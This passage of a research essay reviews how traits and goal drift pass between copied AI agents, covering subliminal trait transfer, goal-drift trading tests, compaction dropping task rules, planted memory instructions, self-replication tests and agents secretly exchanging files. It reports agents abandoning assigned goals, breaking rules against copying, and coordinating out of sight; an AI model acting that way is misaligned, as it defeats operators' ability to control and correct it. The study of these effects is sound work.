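In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) uses population genetics to calculate such losses over many generations. In his basic model, the parent's knowledge is a list of items, each with a probability. The child learns from *n* items drawn at random from this list, and the frequencies in that sample become its own probabilities. Diversity, *H*, is the chance that two items drawn at random from the same AI's list differ.

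This is the same genetic drift that reduces variation within organisms grown from *n* founding cells. Each generation again multiplies the expected diversity by (1 − 1/*n*), so after *t* generations

*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

With *n* = 200, the expected diversity after 100 generations is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61% of the original.

Rare items can disappear long before diversity falls noticeably. An item that makes up one in 200 of the parent's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, while expected diversity falls by only 0.5% in that generation. Once the item is gone, further sampling from the lineage can't bring it back.

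Adding real data slows the loss of diversity, and Gilestro found that the number of real samples matters more than their share of the data. If each generation receives *m* real samples and many more from its parent, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more real samples, because an item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

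Trained networks depart from the formula because they don't copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro's text-like sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly. An image generator produced its most common outputs too often and lost diversity faster. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and produced only one after fifteen generations. When about 10% of the images in each generation were real, it kept all thirty.

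A stored earlier version can also return lost abilities to a lineage. Gilestro trained three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six skills over six generations. Each child continued from its parent's adapter, a small set of trained weights added to an otherwise fixed model. Lineages that merged with a contemporary in every generation ended with an average accuracy of 0.27. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66 and did better in all three runs. But lineages that never merged reached 0.80, so merging brought no overall benefit here, even with an ancestor.

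Gilestro compares the stored ancestor to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own earlier generations. An ancestor lacks only what the lineage has learned since, whereas a contemporary may have learned conflicting conventions, such as answering "1" or "2" where the lineage answers "yes" or "no". However, moving the conflicting skills to different generations did not change when the collapse happened, so conflict alone does not explain its timing.

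### Chains that return to what learners expect

In iterated learning, each learner sees only what the previous one produced, then produces the material for the next. Chance affects which items survive, as in genetic drift, but the learners' expectations also push the chain in a particular direction. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges on their prior, meaning what they expected before they saw any data, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explains. What the first learner knew eventually makes no difference. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) notes that the proof assumes all the learners share the same prior and choose answers at random in proportion to their beliefs.

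A simple version shows how this affects retention. Suppose each copy of the company's agent expects to run the test suite before 95% of merges, and gives this expectation as much weight as *k* observed merges. The copy then reads records of *n* merges by its parent. Its average starting rate is

(*k* × 95% + *n* × parent's rate) / (*k* + *n*),

so *r* = *n*/(*n* + *k*). After *t* copies, *r*ᵗ of the original deviation remains on average. With *k* = 10 and records of ten merges, *r* is 0.5 and only 3% of the deviation remains after five copies. With records of 90 merges, *r* is 0.9 and 59% remains. A narrower bottleneck returns the lineage to its launch behaviour faster in this model.

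Experiments with people support the same conclusion. Kalish and colleagues asked each participant to learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever pattern they had started from.

Iterated learning can also amplify slight preferences in neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks. The networks learned words such as "at least three", which remain true as the number rises, slightly more easily than words for irregular sets of numbers. Over many generations, languages that began with random meanings shifted towards the easier kind of word.

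The need for output to be usable can counter this pull towards whatever is easiest to learn. Kirby and colleagues (2015) found that chains of learners with no pressure to communicate produced degenerate languages. When learners needed to communicate, the languages had reusable parts that made them both learnable and expressive. An agent's notes may face a similar pressure if its successors have to use them to complete tasks.

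Losing information in transmission can sometimes help. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes simulations in which a very narrow channel pushed messages towards an even spread of probabilities. When the true probabilities were close to even, chains of learners using this channel did better than individual learners. A lossy summary could likewise help the company's agent if it omits a bad habit and the agent's behaviour at launch was right.

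Researchers have less evidence on how working knowledge passes between language models. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists earlier work on how text, cooperation and invented languages change along chains of models. None of that work measured how well task knowledge survives in tasks whose true rules the researchers knew.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

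Training data can transmit a trait even when the data never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal.

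Traits transfer most strongly when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

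*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which shared features matter, using versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Some had the same random starting weights, and some had seen the training data in the same order. The table gives the share of runs in which a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical rise in that probability in those runs.

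| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but most of the effect depends on one. Agents in one company's fleet usually run the same weights file, which is the most favourable condition for transfer.

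Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained an adapter of certain sizes, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the text that software places before a conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the 8.9% before training.

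The inherited trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait can miss what the student inherited.

Most of these experiments cover a single generation, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

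The first handover preserved 55.6% of the trait's rate, while later ones each preserved about 90% of the previous rate on average. Assuming 55.6% retention at every step would have badly underestimated how long the trait lasted, because only about 0.3% of the original rate would have remained by the tenth generation. However, the figures come from three lineages, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter.

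Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the values computed inside them were still shifted towards the teachers' preference on every question. When the researchers added such a shift to an untreated model, it mentioned owls even without the default prompt. An operator who tests a retrained agent under one prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait that appears under another.

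## Which drifted traits a restart removes

A restart removes habits that exist only in the runtime state, but not habits that training has put into the weights. The company whose agent skips the test suite could therefore erase the habit by restarting the agent. It could also use selection, making more copies of some agents than of others.

Erasing takes one step, and nobody has to know which habits are bad, but useful notes disappear too.

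Selecting which agents to copy can preserve useful traits, but it removes only traits that make an agent less likely to be copied. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each month replaces those that close the fewest tickets with full-state copies of those that close the most. An agent that insults customers may lose tickets to other agents and be replaced. An agent that skips tests saves time on every merge, so it closes more tickets and is copied more often. If ten agents skip tests at the start and each leaves 1.2 times as many copies per month as the others, about half the agents will skip tests after twelve months. Selection would work against the habit only if the company also counted the bugs that untested merges let through when it ranked the agents.

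### Drift that passes with the record

Erasing an agent's record matters only if the record affects what a copy does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated trading task in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. A language model managed a fictional firm's portfolio, and its system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. News reports and emails then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an instruction to change goals. Every stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades.

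All four models drifted to some degree. In one version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal before switching to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 steps on the temporary goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

Arike and colleagues then altered the record to find out why. When they replaced the first phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, most drift scores fell. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, the scores rose with the number of random replies. The agents seemed to drift because they imitated their past actions, rather than because they lost track of a prompt far back in the text. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They also swapped records between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet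 had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs with its own record, but sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) expanded this swap into a larger experiment with newer models. Each model's main goal was profit, but it received messages favouring low emissions. Each model first ran for 30 steps from a fresh start. The researchers then gave the other models the record of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and each continued that run for ten more steps. They repeated each trading experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the available stocks and the messages.

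The drift score at each step was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that match the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in matching stocks and 1 if it is all in conflicting ones.

Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 steps when started fresh. When they inherited GPT-4o-mini's record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and generally made trades that increased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before acting. They usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

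The researchers also used the version with a temporary goal. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps reducing emissions and then ten more steps in which it should have pursued profit, before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of 0 within ten steps, and it was also the only model to resist drift consistently across the trading tests. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested each new budget for profit, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

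Those inherited stocks can keep the score high. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had put 30 budgets of $10 million into low-emission stocks, and its successor put the next ten into profitable stocks without selling anything. *M* would be $300 million out of $400 million, so the drift score would be 0.75 even though every new purchase served the right goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use the whole budget, including existing investments. But a portfolio is held on an outside system, so a fresh agent at a real fund would start without the old record and still find the old portfolio. The experiment did not include this combination.

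In a goal-reversal test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, and the model continued for ten more steps with its own earlier record. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet in reasoning mode usually succeeded. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely. This test is the closest to editing the seed prompt of a full-state copy, and it suggests that the edit may have no effect on some models while the old record remains.

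How often a model obeyed the system prompt in a simpler test did not predict these results. When a user message contradicted the prompt from the start, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital task, with five seeds per experiment. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the queue had in the wrong order. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs, and moving one uninsured patient to the front of a correct queue puts two of them in the wrong order, for a score of 0.5. Drift in this task moved the agent towards what most people would consider better treatment, and a restart would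 erase that too.

Most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's record in the hospital task. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after inheriting a record made under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in the version with a temporary goal. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The agent can also reorder the whole queue at every step, so an earlier agent's choices may be easier to undo.

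The evidence is narrow. Every takeover in the main trading test used the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ten seeds don't measure how much results depend on the parent. In most tests, one model received a different model's record, whereas a full-state copy normally runs on its parent's weights. Menon and colleagues finished their experiments in early February 2026, so they did not test later models.

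### A simple model of drift over many copies

The trading tests cover one handover, but small changes can add up over many. The following model is an illustration and does not come from measurements of agents. Let *z* be an agent's acquired deviation from launch behaviour at the end of its run, and *z*′ the same quantity for its copy. The copy starts with the share *r* of its parent's deviation and acquires a further amount *e* during its own run:

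*z*′ = *rz* + *e*.

The new deviation *e* doesn't depend on *z*. Its mean, *b*, is the drift the work tends to produce, and its variance, *s*², comes from chance.

If the mean settles at a value *m*, then *m* = *rm* + *b*, which gives *m* = *b*/(1 − *r*). If the variance settles at *V*, then *V* = *r*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *r*²). These results require *r* to be below 1. At *r* = 1, the agent in position *t* of the lineage has a mean deviation of *tb* and a variance of *ts*², so both grow without limit. For *b* = 1 and *s*² = 1, the model gives:

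| Retention (*r*) | Mean of tenth agent | Variance of tenth agent | Long-run mean | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

Even at *r* = 0, the mean deviation at the end of a run is *b*, because a restarted agent starts with no deviation and then drifts again. To reduce that drift, the company has to make the runs shorter or change the work.

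Suppose the company's agent runs the test suite before 95% of merges at launch, and each month-long run lowers that rate by 6 percentage points. With monthly copies, the average rate at the end of a run would eventually fall to 83% at *r* = 0.5 and 35% at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1, it would reach zero in the sixteenth month, at which point the model stops applying because the rate can't fall further.

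A lineage can also use full-state copies most of the time and restart occasionally. If every tenth handover is a fresh restart, the variance rises from 1 to 10 and then drops back to 1. Its average over the cycle is 5.5, close to the long-run value for *r* = 0.9.

The model assumes that existing drift doesn't cause more drift, but the trading results cast doubt on this. Some models drifted further after inheriting a drifted record, and the messages in the task praised the agent once it had drifted. If the mean of *e* is *b* + *gz*, each unit of existing deviation adds *g* units during a run. The mean deviation then settles only if *r* + *g* is below 1, at *b*/(1 − *r* − *g*). With *r* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.1, it grows without limit even though each handover removes a tenth of the deviation.

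### What a restart leaves in place

The model also assumes that a restart returns the agent to its launch behaviour. A restart will not fix a habit that the agent already had at launch or that something outside the agent produces.

Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for a tendency in the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to wrap up work too early as the context window fills. Starting a new agent with an empty window helped, but presumably only by removing the trigger, since the new agent had the same weights. The behaviour largely went away when Anthropic's engineer switched to Claude Opus 4.5.

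A restart also does not remove a fault in the seed prompt. An earlier version of Menon and colleagues' trading prompt did not make explicit that "the entire budget" included stocks the agent already held. GPT-5-mini struggled to eliminate drift under that prompt after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, but eliminated it consistently once the researchers added a clarifying sentence.

Files can survive because the operator doesn't know where they all are. When OpenClaw is switched off and on again, it reloads its memory files, along with any of the planted content that Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, so this is not a fresh restart. Some agents also keep memories in a separate search database, so deleting the text files might leave a planted instruction where the next agent can retrieve it.

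Finally, a restarted agent can drift again if it returns to the same environment. GPT-4o-mini drifted in the trading task from a fresh start, so it would probably drift again if restarted under the same pressure. The slow test suite could likewise cause the company's agent to drift again after a restart.

| Source of the trait | When it returns after a fresh restart | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
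| Weights | At once, or when the same trigger occurs | Retraining or a different model |
| Seed prompt | At once | Editing the prompt |
| Outside files and messages | When the agent reads them | Deleting them or blocking access |
| Environment | Gradually, as the agent works | Changing the conditions |

The timing helps the company find the source. If a fresh agent skips the test suite from its first merge, before it has read any tickets, the weights or the prompt are the likely cause. If it starts skipping later, the company can run another fresh agent on the same tickets with its predecessor's comments removed. If that agent also starts skipping the suite, it probably learned to do so from the time-outs.

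### Muller's ratchet and the stored ancestor

Selection can fail to remove damage even when every harmful trait reduces copying. In 1964, the geneticist Hermann Muller explained how this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex. Each offspring inherits all its parent's harmful mutations and may gain new ones. If the organisms without harmful mutations all happen to die without leaving mutation-free offspring, every later organism has at least one harmful mutation. The organisms with only one are now the healthiest, and the population can lose them in the same way. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because the minimum number of harmful mutations rises but doesn't fall.

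In a standard approximation, a population of *N* has about

*N*e^(−*U*/*h*)

members free of harmful mutations. *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and *h* is the proportion by which each mutation reduces the number of offspring. Suppose the company runs 1,000 agents and replaces them with full-state copies each month. Each copy gains a harmful note with a 10% chance, so *U* = 0.1. If each note reduces copying by 5%, about 135 agents have no harmful notes, and chance is unlikely to remove them all soon. If each note reduces copying by only 2%, about seven agents are clean and a few unlucky months could eliminate them. Mild damage can therefore accumulate more easily than severe damage.

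Sexual reproduction can stop the ratchet by combining undamaged parts of two genomes. Agents could do something similar by exchanging notes, and unlike most organisms, they can also delete what they inherit. More simply, the company can start a new agent from the stored original weights and prompt at any time, so losing the last clean agent is no longer permanent. Gilestro's practice of merging a model with its own ancestor uses the same idea.

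Agents have to be restarted from the ancestor regularly to keep harmful notes from accumulating. If a share *f* of each month's new agents are fresh restarts and selection has no effect, the average number of harmful notes per agent settles where *m* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *U*, which gives *m* = *U*/*f*. With *U* = 0.1, restarting one agent in twenty keeps the average at two. If no agents restart, the average keeps rising. This is the drift model with *r* = 1 − *f*.

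The state the agent restarts from must also be free of the drifted traits. A backup of the company's agent made on 10 September contains whatever harmful notes the agent had by then. An earlier backup is likely to have fewer, but it has less of what the agent learned.

A similar ratchet can operate within a single long run when an agent repeatedly summarises its older context, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that each later compaction works on the output of the previous one and can only discard more information.

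*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in agents that had to rebuild a program without its source code. The task prompt told them not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents were told to keep constraints in their summaries. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

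The original prompt contains the rules as first written, but in these tests the first compaction removed it, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Software that puts the prompt back next to each new summary would restore all three rules every time. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so Salle and colleagues don't blame the missing rules for the start of the cheating.

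### Context resets in practice

Developers of web-search agents have compared compaction with a context reset, which deletes the agent's searches and reasoning and restarts it mid-task from the original question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares the two on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts on the web. Both methods started when the context window was 80% full.

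*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons on 200 BrowseComp tasks and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also reports a test on 200 BrowseComp tasks.

| Model and test | No context management | Summary | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, BrowseComp (DeepSeek's test) | 51.4% | 60.2% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 200 BrowseComp tasks | 43.5% | 48.5% | 58.0% |
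| GPT-OSS-120B, 200 BrowseComp tasks | 39.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B, 200 BrowseComp tasks | 48.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash, 200 BrowseComp tasks | Not given | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2% | 43.5% | 42.0% |

With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The larger gaps favour resets on BrowseComp, probably in part because a reset removes a bad plan. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports that a full context often meant the agent had chosen a poor search plan early and kept following it. Resets raised the agent's scores on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp by about ten points each.

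Another reason is that resets can give the agent more time to work. Step 3.5 Flash took 302 steps with resets and 131 with summaries, so part of its gain may have come from the extra steps. Feng and colleagues separate the chance that an agent finishes from the chance that its answer is correct once it does. Resets made final answers more accurate, but each attempt was less likely to finish because it had less room. If one attempt finishes with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, the chance of finishing within *N* attempts is

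1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

For example, if each attempt has a 30% chance of finishing (*q* = 0.3), four attempts give a 76% chance that at least one finishes. If 80% of the finished answers are correct, the agent that resets succeeds on 61% of tasks. An agent that keeps its whole record might finish 90% of tasks but answer only half of those correctly, succeeding on 45%. Assuming that attempts are independent favors resets, because every attempt has the same weights and question and may repeat the same mistake.

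Resets help less when a task needs a long chain of findings. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a harder search test. On this test, resets combined with a check of the final answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.8 points to 16.82%, compared with a gain of 14.03 points on BrowseComp.

Choosing when to reset is also difficult. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), waiting until the context window is nearly full lets errors influence many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can remove information in the middle of a subtask. A badly timed reset would presumably lose even more.

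For long coding projects, Anthropic's engineer combined resets with a partial handoff, a file describing the current state of the work and the next steps. This gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an empty context without making it start the project over. It also made the system slower and more complex and used more tokens, and it worked only if the file contained enough for the next agent to continue. With Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that software built around a model's weaknesses becomes outdated as models improve.

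### What a restart loses

Resets suit search tasks because an agent can usually find a web page again after losing it from its context. An agent that has worked for a month may have knowledge that exists nowhere else. In Anthropic's self-replication tests, for example, a small model's success rate rose as new instances read their predecessors' notes, which a fresh restart would discard.

The loss is smaller when an agent's work is on disk. Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction made little difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and they argue that agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files. Users' instructions were more easily lost. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A reset to the original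 prompt would lose every instruction the user had added since, except any saved in a file.

Another option is to keep the full history in an archive and show the agent only the parts it needs. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes RECAP, a method that selects passages from the archive at each request. On one set of coding tasks, it used about half as much history as restoring everything and scored 4.1 points higher with one model and 0.8 points higher with another. With the first model, at least one previously omitted passage came back in 70% of the transitions between turns. Keeping the archive prevents repeated compaction from permanently removing useful information, but bad notes also stay in the archive and can return the same way.

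A final calculation, also only an illustration, shows when losing knowledge is worthwhile. Suppose each run adds knowledge worth 3 units and harmful habits that reduce value by 1 unit, and both pass to copies with the same *r*. The long-run net value is (3 − 1)/(1 − *r*), which is 2 for fresh restarts (*r* = 0) and 20 at *r* = 0.9. More inheritance is always better if the knowledge is worth more than the harm, and always worse if it is worth less.

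An intermediate value of *r* is best if harm grows faster than the deviation. Suppose the total harm is the square of the accumulated deviation, which might be the case if a few skipped tests are harmless but many let serious faults through. Ignoring chance differences, the net value is 3/(1 − *r*) − 1/(1 − *r*)². It is 2 at *r* = 0, peaks at 2.25 when *r* is one third, and falls to −70 at *r* = 0.9. The company could do better still by giving the two traits different values of *r*. For instance, someone could edit the handoff file to keep the note about the hanging test and delete the advice to skip the suite.

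## Parents, offspring and individuals among copied agents

The calculations of drift so far treat each copy as the offspring of one parent, which is wrong for some ways of copying. If the company runs its maintenance agent on a second machine because the ticket queue is too long, it may have an agent and its offspring, two siblings, or one agent with twice the capacity. Botanists face a similar choice when a plant spreads by its roots, because they can count the new shoots as offspring or as parts of the same plant.

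### Growth or reproduction

Pando is a grove of quaking aspens in Utah with around 47,000 trunks on one root system. *The Pando Problem*, an online essay about what counts as one AI, says that by some estimates Pando is the largest organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons. The whole grove grew from one fertilised egg. Botanists call it a genet and each trunk a ramet.

Godfrey-Smith shows how easily an argument for counting genets as individuals extends from one case to the next. An oak is one tree with many branches. An aspen grove has the same structure with its connections underground, so it seems to be one tree too. A strawberry's runners are thinner and break easily, but the plant makes new ramets by much the same process. Dandelions can produce seeds without sex, and in 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen described all the dandelions from one fertilisation as a single large tree with no trunk or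 major branches. By the same reasoning, a thousand agents running one weights file would be a single scattered agent.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the principle behind this argument, that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent. By that principle, bacteria that divided without mutating would be growing, not reproducing, yet bacteria clearly reproduce and evolve. He holds that exact duplicates can be two individuals, provided we know which came from which and roughly where one ends and the other begins. Strawberry ramets can evolve if they vary, produce different numbers of further ramets and pass on their differences.

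A parent doesn't have to contribute matter to its offspring. The philosopher Jim Griesemer requires offspring to contain material from their parents, so copying a file to another disk wouldn't count as reproduction. Nor would the copying of retroviruses such as HIV, because the infected cell builds the new virus particles from its own materials. Godfrey-Smith calls reproduction without shared matter "formal reproduction". Since retroviruses evolve, he concludes that evolution doesn't require parents to pass matter to their offspring.

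By these criteria, two running agents are two individuals even while their contents are identical. Moving an agent to a new server and switching off the old server is different, because there is one agent before the move and one after.

The line between reproduction and transformation can also be unclear. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of its kind adopt the same fold, so its "offspring" existed before the prion reached them. Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction. Similarly, if the company's agent leaves a comment that leads another running agent to skip the test suite, the habit spreads without adding an agent.

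### Three family trees

A family tree needs a rule for who descends from whom. For copied agents, a workable rule is that an earlier agent is a parent if the copy would have started differently had that agent acquired something different. This gives three shapes:

```
Fresh restarts        Full-state copies      Shared memories

 file + prompt          file + prompt         file + prompt
 /   |   |   \                |                  /   \
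A    B   C    D               A                 A     B
                             / \                 \   /
                            B   C                  C
                               / \                / \
                              D   E              D   E
```

Agents started by **fresh restarts** are all siblings, even if one starts another. Suppose agent A starts agent B from the original weights file and prompt. A caused B to exist, but B would have started in the same way if a human employee had typed the command. A hundred agents launched in a chain, each starting the next, therefore have the same flat family tree as a hundred agents launched by one employee.

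The weights file can have its own lineage. If each agent sends the next one the weights from its own machine, as in most of Palisade's successful runs, a storage error in one copy can pass to later copies. This doesn't happen if each agent downloads the weights from a public repository instead.

Full-state copies form a branching tree. If the company copies A at the end of September and copies that copy at the end of October, the third agent inherits two months of notes from two different machines. Partial handoffs also form a tree, but each new agent inherits less.

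It may be impossible to say which agent is the parent at a branching point. If the company saves agent A's state, starts it on two new machines and switches off the old one, both new agents have an equal claim to be A. The same problem arises when a bacterium splits in two, which Godfrey-Smith still counts as reproduction.

When copied agents **share memories**, their separate branches rejoin. Similarly, marmosets are usually born as fraternal twins whose placentas linked in the womb, where the embryos exchanged cells, so each newborn has cells from two fertilised eggs. Marmosets make this exchange before birth, but agents can exchange state at any time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents exchanged messages and files in July 2026.

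Parentage then becomes a matter of degree. Suppose ten agents each have their own store of notes. Every week, each agent keeps a share 1 − *s* of its store and replaces the rest with random draws from all ten stores. Let *q*ₜ be the expected share of an agent's notes after *t* weeks that come from its own original store. On average, a tenth of the pooled notes come from any one original store, so

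*q*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *s*)*q*ₜ + *s*/10,

which, starting from *q*₀ = 1, gives

*q*ₜ = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − *s*)ᵗ.

If the agents replace a fifth of their notes each week (*s* = 0.2), *q* is about 39% after five weeks, 20% after ten and 11% after twenty. By then, hardly more of an agent's notes come from its own original set than from any other agent's. The model leaves out newly written notes, which would again give each agent some material of its own.

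Retention measures behaviour rather than shares of notes, and it extends to two parents if we write

copy's deviation = *r*_A × A's deviation + *r*_B × B's deviation.

Suppose agents run the test suite before 95% of merges at launch, but A now does so before 35% and B before 85%. If their joint copy inherits a fraction *r*_A = 0.5 of A's deviation from the launch rate and *r*_B = 0.3 of B's, it starts at 95 − 30 − 3 = 62%. But *r*_A = 0.55 and *r*_B = 0 would also give 62%, so a tester can't work out each parent's influence from one pair. The tester needs copies from several pairs, with a different ratio between the two parents' deviations in each.

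If every agent reads and writes a single shared folder, no agent has a particular parent. Philosophers disagree about whether such a population could evolve by natural selection. Charbonneau (2014) and Papale (2021) argue that selection needs memory and regeneration in the population as a whole, rather than lines of parents and offspring. Zhang and Li (2025) argue the opposite in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*. On Charbonneau and Papale's view, the company's fleet could evolve through its shared folder without such lines.

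### Scoring the ways of copying

Godfrey-Smith devised his measures of bottleneck, germ line and integration for collectives such as bodies and colonies. In an agent, the parts are the weights, prompt, notes, scripts and other files. The scores below extend his scheme to agents, with retention added for comparison.

| Way of copying | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration at the start | Retention |
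|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart | High | High | Low | 0 |
| Partial handoff | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low to intermediate | Usually between 0 and 1 |
| Full-state copy | Low | Low | The same as the parent's | 1 or close to it |

The bottleneck scores follow from how much variable information reaches the copy, which for a partial handoff could be one line or fifty notes.

The stored weights and prompt resemble an animal's germ line, the cells set aside for eggs and sperm, because the agent's work leaves them unchanged. A full-state copy has no such separation, because it inherits the same notes its parent worked with. This is closer to how trees reproduce. Each branch of an oak produces its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation in a branch's growing tip can reach the seeds. A partial handoff falls in between, because the handoff file may exist only for the successor, as an egg does,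 but the parent can write acquired habits into it.

Integration is low at launch, since the harness needs a model but would often work with a different one, and the same prompt would work with either. Over a month the parts come to depend more on one another, as notes refer to scripts and scripts rely on access tokens. A full-state copy inherits these links, but a partial handoff may break them, for instance by including a note but not the script it refers to. Even then, integration is probably modest compared with an animal's, since the company can move a memory file from one agent to another and expect it to be of some use.

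The measures give the most conflicting results for fresh restarts. A restart scores high on bottleneck and germ line, which would suggest clear reproduction in an animal, and it marks exactly where one agent ends and another begins. Yet the running agent leaves no offspring, because the company's weights file is the same for every agent. An animal's egg is also narrow and protected, but it carries genes that distinguish its parent from others.

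Full-state copying scores low on bottleneck and germ line, as a splitting buffalo herd does, but it passes on what distinguishes one agent from another more faithfully than restarting from weights. Treating bottleneck and germ line as signs of reproduction without checking for heredity would therefore rank restarting from weights above full-state copying, which is the wrong order, at least for someone interested in the descent of running agents.

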